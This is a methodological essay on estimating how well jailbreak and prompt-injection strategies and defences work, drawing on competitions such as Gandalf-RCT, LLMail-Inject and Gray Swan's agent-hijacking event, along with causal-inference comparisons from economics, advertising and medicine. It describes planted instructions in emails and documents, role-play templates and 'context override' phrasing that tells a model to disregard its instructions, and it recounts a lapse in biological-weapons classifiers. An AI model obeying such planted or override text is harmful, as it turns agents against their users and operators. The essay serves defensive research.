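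Differences in skill could easily explain the gap between automated and manual success rates. Suppose skilled users solve 85% of challenges and everyone else solves 35%, whichever method they use. If skilled users made up 69% of the automated pairs and 25% of the manual ones, the expected success rates would be 69.5% and 47.5%, almost exactly what the study found. Skill differences of this size are plausible, since 41.1% of Crucible's users never solved a challenge. Success rates also varied a lot by country. Users in the United States solved 659 challenges in 2,660 sittings, and those in Singapore solved 531 in 4,051, about half as many per sitting.

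Differences in effort could explain the gap even more easily. If 31% of the manual pairs came from people who were never going to try seriously, and none of the automated pairs did, the serious attackers in both groups would have solved about 69.5%. Serious attempts would only have to be 1.46 times as common among the automated pairs as among the manual ones. This ratio is well below the E-value because trying seriously makes such a large difference to success.

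Automation probably helps, because a script can send hundreds of variations when a person might give up sooner. But the 22-point gap likely overstates the effect, because the manual group must include many casual visitors. We can't tell from the log whether the true effect is 15 points or two.

### Competitions with set goals

In a competition, the organisers choose the goals and can hide which model is which, so participants can't pick the model with the weakest reputation. Dziemian and colleagues did both in their competition on hijacking AI agents. Most models drew 130 to 160 attackers, and attacks didn't clearly succeed more often against the models that drew more. This makes the comparison between models fairly credible.

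The comparison between strategies is much weaker. The researchers used language models to sort the attacks into 27 strategies, with an average of four labels per attempt. The top three, one of them a form of persuasion, succeeded 4.3%, 4.1% and 4.0% of the time. They could easily be equally good, since the difference between first and third has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Even that is probably too small, because it treats every attempt as independent. Dziemian and colleagues warn that some participants sent many attacks using the same strategy, which they left in because they saw no clear way to remove the duplication.

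One person's idea can affect how successful a strategy looks. The researchers found that one user made 63 successful attacks with a single role-play template. With minor changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If that user had preferred a different approach, role-play might have looked less dangerous. The most effective strategies also differed between kinds of agent, so a strategy's overall rank depends on which scenarios people spent their time on.

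Dziemian and colleagues then re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could handle them. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest model to break, with a success rate of 8.5%. In the replay, 45% of the attacks worked against it, fewer than against Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) or Nova 1 Premier (51%). Using the same attacks on every model removes the effect of attackers' choices about what to send each one, but the attacks still aren't representative, because each had already succeeded at least once and most came from attempts against the weaker models. Some also failed when repeated on the model they had originally broken, which is a reason to distrust results based on a single try.

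*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attackers succeeded 27.1% of the time when they planted instructions in material the agent would read, and 5.7% of the time when they addressed the agent directly. Planted instructions did better in all three categories of harm where both routes occurred. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% for planted instructions and 4.2% for direct ones. The overall average in this comparison is 12.7%, higher than the 3.4% for all attempts, because it uses a different unit.

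The gap between the two routes is too large to dismiss, but topic choice could still explain part of it. According to Gray Swan (2025), which ran the competition, the target behaviours were split between the routes, so attackers using planted instructions were often pursuing different goals from those using the other route. The categories are too broad to correct for this. A fairer test would set the same goal for both routes.

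Attackers also varied widely in skill. On Gray Swan's leaderboard, the top ten of almost 2,000 participants found 8,955 distinct breaks, at least 14% of all successes. Timing may also have distorted the results. OpenAI's o3 joined near the end and received 13,958 attempts, compared with 118,905 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By then, attackers had practised for weeks and had a stock of attacks that worked on other models, so the 2.50% success rate of attacks on o3 may be too high, as *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* acknowledges.

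In the small classroom study in Rome, Giarrusso and colleagues found success rates from 9.4% for obfuscation to 17.2% for attacks that gradually corrupt the conversation, with persuasion at 14.4%. The gap between persuasion and obfuscation is about five points, with a margin of error of more than six. The ranking of composite strategies depended on one of the nine tasks, which had a success rate of 48%, far above the others. When the researchers left that task out, a well-known role-play combination became the most effective composite strategy, but it had been tried in only 22 conversations and worked in seven.

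In 2022 Anthropic released transcripts of crowdworkers attacking its early models. Giarrusso and colleagues note that the company had tagged the attack techniques but didn't publish the tags, so anyone who wanted to compare strategies had to label the transcripts again. The models are long obsolete, so the dataset is now mainly of historical interest.

### How common attacks are

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* combines 2,224,629 conversations from six public datasets. The researchers counted 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 failed attempts, so about 5% of the conversations contained an attempt and about a third of the attempts worked.

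Those percentages depend heavily on what counts as a jailbreak. The researchers used automatic toxicity scores and ignored the user's intentions. A conversation counted as an attempt if the user's messages were toxic, and as a success if the model's were toxic too. Under this definition, swapping obscene jokes with a chatbot counts as a successful jailbreak, while politely extracting instructions for something dangerous may not count as an attempt. The researchers chose it because intent is hard to measure in real conversations, which is a fair reason, but it can miss the dangerous requests that safety teams mostly care about.

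The sample isn't typical of ordinary use either. Two of the datasets came from hacking events at the DEF CON security conference, and a third came from a site where people shared their wildest ChatGPT conversations. A lab could do much better by drawing a random sample of its own traffic and having people check it for attempts at specific harms.

### Finding attacks that nobody planned for

Logs also often reveal attacks that test designers never thought of. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 839 participants tried to make an AI email assistant send a message without permission. Their 461,640 submissions contained 208,095 different prompts. Many read like normal office emails and relied on social pressure, whereas existing benchmarks mostly repeated a few fixed templates.

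The existing benchmarks had made defenses look more effective than they were. Meta SecAlign, a model with special training against planted instructions, failed on less than 5% of the attacks in those benchmarks but on 32% of those from the competition. Text classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of the attacks, because they couldn't reliably tell them from legitimate requests in an email. An experiment that assigned people to strategies from the old benchmarks would have measured those strategies accurately but missed the more effective ones used in the competition.

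After the first phase, the organisers used the attacks to improve the defences. They added a blocklist that also caught paraphrases, updated one classifier and rewrote the instructions for the language model that screened emails. Then they invited people to attack again, which forced participants to find new attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues could learn a lot from the second phase about which attacks survived, but comparing its success rate with the first phase's wouldn't isolate the effect of the new defences, because the second phase had 24 levels instead of 40 and 110 new teams joined.

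People who attack AI systems for pay or for fun can still differ from criminals, whose attacks appear only in logs of real use. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) presents cases of people abusing Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic also tries to estimate how much harm AI added, which is much harder than documenting the abuse because investigators never observe what the same people would have done without it.

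### Eleven months without a log

These findings all depend on a log existing. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that from May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the gap in detail. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without checks that could have stopped even a low-level threat actor.

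The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic, so nothing from these platforms reached reviewers. An analyst counting classifier alerts could not have told a platform full of attacks from one with none.

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors had written, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

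This is reassuring, but how much so depends on the share of misuse the search would have caught. If Claude flagged half of all misuse and staff recognised everything it flagged, the chance of missing all of five cases would have been only 3%. If Claude flagged a tenth, the chance of missing all of 28 cases would have been about 5%. The red-teaming transcripts are another weak point, because Anthropic says a threat actor could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors. If the 30 transcripts were a random sample of the 378, staff would have had a 5% chance of seeing no real misuse even if 34 of the 378 contained it.

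Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it says the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us", and it raised its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the document, treats the correction as a sign that there may be further errors.

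The Next Web describes a second incident on the same platforms, in which a few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could access for about two weeks without the classifiers that block harmful biology requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

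## A game that randomized the defences but not the attacks

The security company Lakera launched Gandalf, its password-extraction game, in May 2023, and more than a million people have played it. In October and November 2024, Lakera ran a randomized version called Gandalf-RCT. Pfister and colleagues presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025. In the experiment, 15,448 users submitted 279,675 prompts over 36,286 sessions, each covering one player's attempts at one level.

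Players win a level by typing in the correct password, so the researchers didn't need a judge to decide which attacks worked. The game ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, which are long out of date, so the success rates don't show how secure current models are. The experiment's design is still useful because the game assigned safeguards at random and let players choose their own attacks.

### What chance decided

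Each player got a random model and a random setup and kept both throughout the game. In the general setup, the chatbot would talk about anything. In the summarization setup, it summarized whatever text the player submitted, which imitates an attack hidden in a document. In the third setup, it was supposed to discuss only wizards.

Players then worked through six levels. The first had no defence, and the second had a weak prompt, meaning a short set of instructions to the chatbot. The next three came in random order:

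- a word filter, which blocked exchanges depending on the words they contained
- an AI checker, in which the same model reviewed each exchange and could block the reply
- a strong prompt, with much more detailed instructions

The filter and the checker worked on top of the weak prompt. The final level combined all three middle defences. Players had to beat each level to reach the next, and a short description hinted at the defence they faced.

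On 23 October, partway through the experiment, Lakera raised the share of new players assigned to GPT-4 from 10% to 37.5% and cut GPT-3.5's share from 60% to 25%, because some combinations had too little data. Players who got GPT-4 therefore tended to arrive later. This could matter because Lakera was also gradually showing the experiment to more of its visitors, and until 21 October a bug put a wrong password beside the right one in the general setup's strong prompt. Pfister and colleagues believe the bug made little difference, but they didn't check. The safest analysis would compare players within each period and then average the differences, but the published failure rates seem to pool both periods.

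### What the failure rates can support

The main measure is the attacker failure rate, the share of sessions in which the player never found the password. In the general setup, the rates were:

| Level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Weak prompt | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Word filter | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| AI checker | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
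| Strong prompt | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Combined | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The failure rate includes players who quit. About a tenth of players failed even the first level, where the chatbot gave the password to anyone who asked, so some must have lost interest or misunderstood the game. Players could also switch to the ordinary version of Gandalf at any time. Even when every visitor saw the experiment first, only about 30% of prompts went to its levels. Players can therefore have a high failure rate against a defence partly because it is boring to attack.

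The random order makes the three middle defences fairly comparable for players using the same model in the same setup. After beating the weak prompt, each player had an equal chance of facing any of the three. The strong prompt did much better than the other two with every model in the general setup. Only each player's first middle level gives a strictly clean comparison, because players had to beat it to reach the second. But so few players beat the strong prompt that this probably doesn't affect its lead.

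This comparison is between three particular defences, though, so its results may not hold for prompts, filters and checkers in general. Pfister and colleagues say they put more work into the strong prompt than into the AI checker. The checker might have done much better with the same amount of work.

The evidence that a narrower task helps is cleaner. With GPT-4, players solved an average of 1.73 levels in the general setup, 1.37 in the wizard setup and 1.28 in the summarization setup. The order was the same for the other two models. These averages include everyone who played, even those who got stuck early, so they aren't skewed by which players reached the later levels.

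Narrowness itself may not have caused the difference, because the setups also had different instructions, examples and word filters. The wizard setup's filter, for instance, blocked any message that didn't mention wizards. Randomization shows that these versions of the narrower tasks were harder to attack, but a different summarization tool might not be harder to attack.

A defence can also have a high attack failure rate because it refuses almost everything. To check for this, Pfister and colleagues sent the same harmless prompts to every defence in the general setup. With GPT-4, the combined defence refused 1.9% of ordinary prompts and 26.3% of prompts they wrote to look suspicious. The strong prompt alone refused 0.2% and 3.5%. The word filter accounts for most of this difference, since it refused 3.4% and 26.3% by itself.

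### The players who survived

The last two rows of the table look wrong. With GPT-4, players' failure rate was 0.93 against the strong prompt, but adding the word filter and the AI checker seemed to lower it to 0.78. A prompt that gets past all three defences should also get past the strong prompt alone, apart from some randomness in the model's replies, so the combined defence should be at least as hard for any given player to beat as the strong prompt alone.

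This is probably because different people played the two levels. Everyone who reached the final level had already beaten the strong prompt, which stopped 93% of the players who tried it.

A simple example gives almost exactly these figures. Suppose 1,000 people face the strong prompt, and 100 of them are experts. Half of the experts beat it, but only 2% of the novices do, so 50 experts and 18 novices go on to the final level. Suppose also that the combined defence is harder for everyone, and only 30% of experts and 1% of novices can beat it. About 15 of the 68 will then succeed. People's failure rate is 0.93 against the strong prompt and 0.78 against the combined defence. If all 1,000 had faced the combined defence, their failure rate would have been 0.96.

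Chance could explain some of the real gap, because few people got that far. Pfister and colleagues don't give the number for GPT-4, but their other figures imply at least 23 players. The winners averaged 86.6 attempts each, and no whole number of attempts divided among fewer than five winners rounds to 86.6, so at least five players won. With a failure rate of 0.78, five winners means 23 players, and more winners would mean more players. If there were exactly 23, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.58 to 0.90. A defence that stops 93% of players would lose to five or more of 23 only about 2% of the time, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

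The paper also gives a much lower success rate for the final level, 2.9% of the people who played it in the general setup. This figure seems to come from dividing the 0.7% of all players who won by the 24.4% who supposedly beat all three middle levels. The 24.4% is too high, because only 62.4% of players beat the weak prompt and at most 18% of those who faced the strong prompt beat it, so no more than about 11% can have beaten all three. The 24.4% may be the share who beat at least one.

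The same pattern appears at earlier levels, which many more people played. In the summarization setup with GPT-4o-mini, the weak prompt had a failure rate of 0.81. Adding a word filter seemed to reduce the rate to 0.55, but again, everyone who faced the filter had already beaten the weak prompt.

Learning could produce the same pattern without any difference in skill. Someone who has just found a way past the weak prompt can reuse it at the next level and only has to work out how to avoid the filter. By the final level, players had practised against every part of the combined defence, and they were probably also more persistent than those who had dropped out. The GPT-4 winners made an average of 86.6 attempts at the final level, compared with 33.9 at the strong-prompt level, which suggests that the final level was harder and that its players were willing to keep going.

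The failure rates can't be used to separate the effect of skill from the effects of learning and persistence. Randomly sending some players from the weak prompt straight to the combined defence, and the rest to the strong prompt, would have allowed a fair comparison, because both groups would have had the same practice and, on average, the same skill.

Medical trials have a similar problem when researchers compare patients who are still alive after several years. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) describes a hypothetical trial of a breast cancer treatment that halves the yearly risk of relapse or death for patients with one type of tumour and does nothing for patients with another. The two types are equally common in both groups at the start, but the treatment keeps more patients of the first type in the trial. As a result, the treatment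 appears to cut the yearly risk by 17% in the first year and 22% in the fifth, although its effect on each type of patient never changes. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* describes this as a loss of randomization over time.

Dumas and Stensrud recommend comparing the share of all the original patients who survive to a given date. The average number of levels solved also includes everyone who started, so the result for narrower tasks is more reliable than the failure rate at the final level.

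This problem also affects comparisons between models. In the summarization setup, the word filter had almost the same failure rate with GPT-4o-mini (0.55) as with GPT-4 (0.57). But only 19% of the players who faced the weak prompt with GPT-4o-mini had beaten it, compared with 47% with GPT-4. The players who went on to attack GPT-4o-mini's word filter were probably better, so that defence may have been stronger than its failure rate suggests.

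### Replaying the same attacks

Another way to compare defences is to send them all the same attacks. Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt from each middle-level session in the general and wizard setups and tried it against all three middle defences. They left out attacks that the weak prompt could stop. Only 14.5% of the remaining attacks were blocked by all three defences, so they often caught different attacks and combining them should help.

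The replay compares defences on identical prompts, but it doesn't measure how many people would beat each one, because players wrote those prompts for a particular defence and would have changed them if they had faced another.

This is a bigger problem for a second test, which simulated locking players out after the defence had flagged several of their prompts. Pfister and colleagues used sessions that had ended with a prompt that got past all three defences. A limit of three flagged prompts would have ended 75% of these sessions before the player won. But the players didn't know about any limit, so they had no reason to be careful. With a real lockout, some would have experimented less or opened a new account.

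Lakera's next game also combined random assignment with a replay. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 947 players one of seven models to attack in ten scenarios involving AI agents. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful attacks on all seven models, chose the 210 that worked best on average, and used them to test 34 models.

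The results depend on the choice of attacks. The chosen 210 had an average score of 0.56 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for the weaker attacks the researchers released publicly. Selecting attacks that worked on the original seven models may also make the test harder for those models than for the others. The ranking changed little when Bazinska and colleagues tried several ways of selecting the attacks.

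### Estimating the effect of an attack nobody assigned

Pfister and colleagues also wanted to know which attacks worked best. They labelled players' prompts with nine categories, including persuasion, fiction and obfuscation, using a simple classifier that they trained on 100 to 200 hand-labelled examples per category. They then estimated what they call the interventional attacker success rate:

E[Y | setup, do(attack category)]

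Y is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the attack category instead of letting the player choose it. The formula therefore describes a hypothetical experiment in which players in a given setup face a random combination of level and model and must use a particular category of attack.

The actual players chose their attacks after reading a description of the defence, so they might have saved obfuscation for the word filter, for example. Pfister and colleagues drew a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to show which differences they needed to remove. In their graph, the setup affects both the choice of attack and its success, and so does the combination of level and model. The attack category also affects success. If nothing else affects both the choice and the result, the success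 rate for attack a in setup s is:

Σ P(d | s) × E[Y | a, s, d]

Here d is a combination of level and model, and P(d | s) is how common that combination is in setup s. This is the standardization described earlier, with defences in place of groups of attackers. The researchers excluded the final level because it had too little data. For attacks that obfuscated the player's own message, they could adjust only for level, not model.

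The paper's most interesting result concerns "context override", which means telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. After adjustment, its success rate was about 0.5 in the summarization setup and 0.2 in the general setup. The paper lists these two numbers in the opposite order, but it also says that context override worked much better in summarization, and its explanation makes sense only if that is true. A chatbot that summarizes documents should treat the player's text as material to summarize, so the player has to make it follow the text as an instruction, whereas the general chatbot already treats messages as instructions.

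That explanation is plausible, but the graph omits player skill. Pfister and colleagues don't report whether better players preferred certain attacks. If better players did, those attacks would look more effective than they are, even after adjusting for level and model.

The difference in context override between setups could also partly reflect skill. Only 25.6% of players in the summarization setup beat the weak prompt, compared with 62.4% in the general setup, so those who reached the middle levels of the summarization setup were probably more skilled. The game assigned setups at random, but players chose their attacks afterwards. Comparing only the players who chose context override can therefore introduce collider bias, which can affect even randomized trials, as *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) explains.

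Still, skill would have to matter a lot to explain the whole difference. If, whichever attack they used, skilled players won 60% of the time and others 20%, skilled players would have to make up three-quarters of context override's users in summarization and none in the general setup. With success rates of 90% and 10%, skilled players' shares would have to be a half and an eighth. Some real difference between the setups seems more likely, although it could be much smaller than 30 points.

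The estimates also use only each player's last prompt at each level, which causes the selection bias described earlier. A success rate of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of all context-override prompts worked. Using only last prompts also credits the final prompt alone when a player pieced the password together from several replies.

Lakera has published the full set of prompts, so other researchers could try to adjust for skill, using the number of attempts each player needed to beat the weak prompt as a rough measure. Comparing players who needed similar numbers of attempts would remove some of the bias, but a player can beat an easy level quickly by luck or because they already know one attack that works on it.

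## How close adjusted observational estimates come to experimental ones

Adjusting Lakera's data for skill would probably bring the estimates closer to the truth, but we would need an experiment to know how close. Researchers in economics, advertising and medicine have measured this kind of error by estimating an effect from a randomized experiment, then again from data in which the treatment was not randomly assigned. The two estimates nearly matched in some cases and differed by a factor of more than 500 in others.

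### Job training

The best-known comparison is LaLonde's (1986) *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*. He studied an American programme from the 1970s that guaranteed disadvantaged people a job for 9 to 18 months and chose participants at random from qualified applicants. After the programme ended, participants earned more than the control group, by $851 a year for women and $886 for men. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have had to do.

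With one of the surveys, he got these estimates for women:

| Method | Effect on yearly earnings |
|---|---|
| Experiment | $851 |
| Survey, no adjustment | −$3,363 |
| Survey, adjusted for age, schooling and race | −$2,650 |
| Survey, comparing growth in earnings since 1975 | $3,578 |
| Survey, adjusted for earlier earnings and all other recorded traits | $536 or $1,041 |

The last row has two figures because the estimate depended on whether the adjustment included welfare receipt. Some of these estimates are quite close to the experimental result, but an economist without the experiment would have had little basis for choosing them over the others.

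One problem was that the survey groups were very different from the trainees. The men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while men in the two surveys earned about $14,000 and $19,000. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, tried modern methods on a subset of the men with two years of earlier earnings on record. The experimental effect for this subset was $1,794, but the unadjusted comparisons with the survey groups gave −$8,497 and −$15,204.

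With the first survey, several methods came close to the experimental estimate, and the others did too once Imbens and Xu dropped people who had no counterpart in the other group. With the second survey, dropping such people also made the methods' estimates similar, but the estimates were negative, implying that training reduced earnings. The experimental estimate for the remaining trainees was a gain of $306, although the samples were small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

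Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, using the same methods to estimate the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, which must be zero because the training had not yet begun. The experimental data gave roughly zero, but every method gave a large loss in earnings with both surveys. The good match with the first survey was therefore probably partly luck.

A study of Massachusetts lottery players passed a placebo test. The study had data on earnings for the six years before each win, which probably captured most of the relevant differences between winners of large and small prizes.

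### Advertising on Facebook

Facebook's data are more like an attack log, because the platform records the behaviour of huge numbers of users, and that behaviour affects which ads they see. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2018), Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues analysed 15 campaigns that Facebook had run as experiments. For each campaign, Facebook randomly chose some users and blocked them from seeing the ads. The rest could see the ads, but many didn't, for instance because they rarely logged in or because other advertisers outbid the campaign.

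For the observational estimates, the researchers ignored the control group and compared people who saw the ads with people who could have seen them but didn't. They measured lift, the percentage by which the ads raised the purchase rate among people who saw them. Three campaigns show how much the results varied:

| Campaign | Experiment | No adjustment | Adjusted, using all recorded variables |
|---|---|---|---|
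| Study 4 | 73% | 316% | 37% to 100% |
| Study 9 | 2.4% | 4,074% | 1,306% to 1,724% |
| Study 15 | 2.4% | 126% | −14% to −12% |

In seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the adjusted estimates were consistently off by more than a factor of three, though an advertiser who had seen only Study 4 might reasonably have trusted the adjustment. The researchers suspect that the estimates in Study 9 were so far off because only 6.6% of eligible users saw the ads, which left Facebook's targeting system plenty of room to pick out likely buyers.

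The usual checks did not reveal this error. After matching, the people who had seen the ads closely resembled those who hadn't on the recorded variables. The researchers also calculated that, for some campaigns, removing the remaining error would have required a missing variable with more explanatory power than all the recorded variables combined.

More data and better methods helped, but not enough. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the comparison with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. They tried matching, which compares users who were about equally likely to see the ad, and double machine learning, which also predicts who would have bought the product anyway. The median lifts were:

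| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning gave an estimate closer to the experimental result than the unadjusted comparison did about four times in five, and it removed at least half of the error in more than half of cases. But about three-quarters of its estimates still differed from the experimental result by more than chance would explain.

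Gordon and colleagues attribute the gap between their observational and experimental estimates mostly to the limits of their data. Facebook holds an auction each time a user might see an ad, and it keeps updating its predictions of what that user will do. Most of the researchers' data about each user dated from the Sunday before the campaign, and they had no record of the individual auctions. They point to a study by Tunuguntla, who built his own bidding system, recorded the details of each bid, and got an estimate close to the experimental one.

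### Hormone therapy and copied drug trials

A well-known disagreement between observational and randomized studies in medicine concerns hormone therapy for menopause. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a 1998 analysis that pooled observational studies and found that women on combined hormones had 0.66 times the usual risk of coronary heart disease. In 2002, a randomized trial of more than 16,000 women found 1.29 times the usual risk.

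Women who chose menopausal hormone therapy probably differed from those who didn't in ways that affected their health. According to *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments*, one observational study got results similar to those of the randomized trials after adjusting for socioeconomic status. But the two kinds of study also estimated somewhat different effects. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* reports that women in the trials were older and had more existing disease, and that the effects depended partly on when women started treatment.

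Many medical researchers now try to avoid this second problem through target trial emulation. They write down the trial they would like to run, including who could join, what the treatments are and when follow-up starts, then match each part as closely as they can using existing records. The start of follow-up can matter a great deal. In a Swedish study of when to begin dialysis, target trial emulation found almost no difference in death rates, in line with the actual trial. Conventional analyses reversed the association, because patients had to survive for a while to count as late starters.

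The largest single project of this kind, RCT-DUPLICATE, used American insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials. Its results correlated with the trials' results at 0.82, and at 0.93 for the 16 trials it emulated most closely. This agreement is far better than in the Facebook results, although the team had picked trials that looked feasible to emulate and decided afterwards which emulations counted as close.

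*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 emulations from 49 studies and found a lower correlation of 0.58, although it was 0.83 for the 62 closest emulations. There was almost no bias on average, but individual estimates often differed from the trial's. Only 59% were within 20% of the trial estimate, and only half of the pairs agreed on whether there was a statistically significant effect.

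These figures may also overstate how closely the two kinds of study agree, because every emulation came after the trial it copied had been published, so the researchers could have known the trial's result. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first. Those observational studies tended to overestimate the treatments' benefits markedly.

When emulations disagreed with trials, the cause was often a difference in design. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, analysed 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE and found that three differences could account for nearly all the disagreement beyond chance:

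- Treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims don't record it.
- The trial made patients stop some of their existing drugs, which doctors wouldn't normally do.
- The drug took a long time to work, and ordinary patients often stopped taking it too soon.

This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the researchers chose these three from ten candidates using only 29 pairs.

### Whether attack logs meet the same conditions

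Adjustment worked best when the data recorded why people got one treatment and not the other. An attack log partly does this, because it contains every refusal the attacker received, and refusals probably cause many changes of strategy. But it doesn't show what attackers read on a forum or tried on another model, and it rarely includes a good measure of skill. A long record of earlier results could stand in for skill, much as six years of earnings did for the lottery players, but most attackers don't leave one. The median user of Crucible, the hacking platform discussed earlier, made only 18 attempts.

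A lab that runs its own automated attacker is in a much better position because it can record the probability with which the program chose each strategy. Those probabilities are the equivalent of Tunuguntla's bidding data.

With human attackers, a lab can at least run a placebo test. Suppose some attackers first use role-play in June. The lab can compare their May results with everyone else's, using the same adjustments as in the June estimate but leaving out the May results. If the future role-players were already doing five points better in May, the June estimate may contain a similar bias. Adjusting for the May results too might remove the bias, but the lab would need results from before May to check.

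Overlap is easier to check. If one kind of attacker almost never used one of the strategies, the lab should leave out that kind of attacker's sessions, and the estimate then applies only to the rest. But LaLonde's data show that several methods can agree closely once the groups overlap and still be wrong.

Designing an observational study to answer the same question as an experiment takes more thought, because attackers change strategy within a session. A lab could follow each session from the attacker's first attempt at a goal, classify it by its opening strategy, such as role-play, and count any success within the next ten attempts, even if the attacker has switched by then. This would estimate the effect of starting with role-play. Estimating the effect of using role-play for all ten attempts would also require adjusting for whatever made attackers switch.

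The three problems that Heyard and colleagues found in drug studies have close parallels in attack logs. An attacker may have developed a prompt on another model before the log begins, just as a patient may start a drug in hospital. An experiment that allows only role-play would stop people from combining role-play with their usual tricks. Gradual persuasion may need 20 messages to work, so it could look weak in a log where most people quit after five but do well in an experiment that paid them to continue.

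### Making the comparison for safeguards

A lab could test how well adjustment works on its own logs by estimating an effect from them, then measuring the same effect in an experiment. It would keep the model version, the other safeguards, the topics and the judge the same in both. The analysts should commit to an adjusted estimate before anyone sees the experimental results, so that they can't choose an adjustment method because its estimate matches those results.

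The lab needs to randomly assign each person a strategy for each topic and have them write new prompts. Resending the logged prompts would mostly reproduce the log's success rates, along with their bias, because a role-play prompt written by an expert still reflects the expert's skill.

The people recruited for an experiment may differ from the attackers in the original log, which would make any disagreement between the two estimates hard to interpret. A lab can avoid this by recruiting a single group and randomly splitting it in two. Half of the attackers choose their own strategies, which produces a new log, and the other half use strategies the lab assigns. Any difference between the two estimates, beyond chance, then comes from letting people choose.

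Comparing the two estimates takes a lot of data. If role-play succeeds in about 20% of sessions and obfuscation in 10%, and each half has 200 sessions per strategy, the difference between the observational and experimental estimates has a standard error of about five points. The lab could easily miss an error as large as the 10-point effect. Reducing the margin of error to three points would take about 8,500 sessions in total.

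Suppose role-play has a ten-point advantage in the raw log, six points after adjustment, and two in the experiment. Adjustment has then removed half of the eight-point error. The Facebook campaigns differed so much that the lab shouldn't assume adjustment would do as well for another pair of strategies. It would need to repeat the comparison across several strategies and models.

The lab could also adjust for the recorded variables in stages to see which ones bring the estimate closer to the experimental result. In the 15 Facebook campaigns, census data helped less than a single score that summarized thousands of facts about each user's behaviour. The lab might find that attackers' earlier results improve the estimate more than their job titles or self-rated skill, and could then start recording those results for everyone.

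## Experiments that assign the strategy in prompts

Researchers can write the attacks themselves instead of letting attackers choose the strategy. They start with a list of harmful requests and write at least two versions of each, one that uses the strategy and a control that doesn't. They send every version to every model many times, each time in a new conversation, and compare how often the models comply.

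When researchers write each request both with and without the strategy, every topic appears equally often in both versions, so easy topics can't make the strategy look better. Attacker skill can't either, because no attackers are choosing between strategies. A model with no access to earlier chats starts each conversation from the same state, so researchers can test it on both versions without one attempt affecting the next. They should still mix the versions in random order, in case the developer updates the model partway through.

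### Combining strategies

A factorial experiment tests every combination of two or more factors. Suppose a lab writes four versions of each request, with and without persuasion and with and without role-play, and gets these success rates:

| | No role-play | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 10% | 15% |
| Persuasion | 20% | 45% |

Persuasion adds 10 points without role-play and 30 points with it, so its main effect is the average, 20 points. Role-play adds 5 points without persuasion and 25 points with it, so its main effect is 15 points. The interaction is the difference between persuasion's two effects, which is also 20 points. Some researchers halve this figure, as Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025) do in *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response*, so readers may want to check which definition a study uses.

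With 100 runs of each of the four versions, each strategy's main effect is estimated from all 400 runs. Two separate experiments would need 400 runs each to be about as precise, and neither would show that the strategies work much better together.

A main effect depends on the mix of versions in the experiment. The 20-point effect of adding persuasion is an average over attacks, half of which include role-play. If only a tenth of real attacks include role-play, adding persuasion would raise the success rate by about 12 points.

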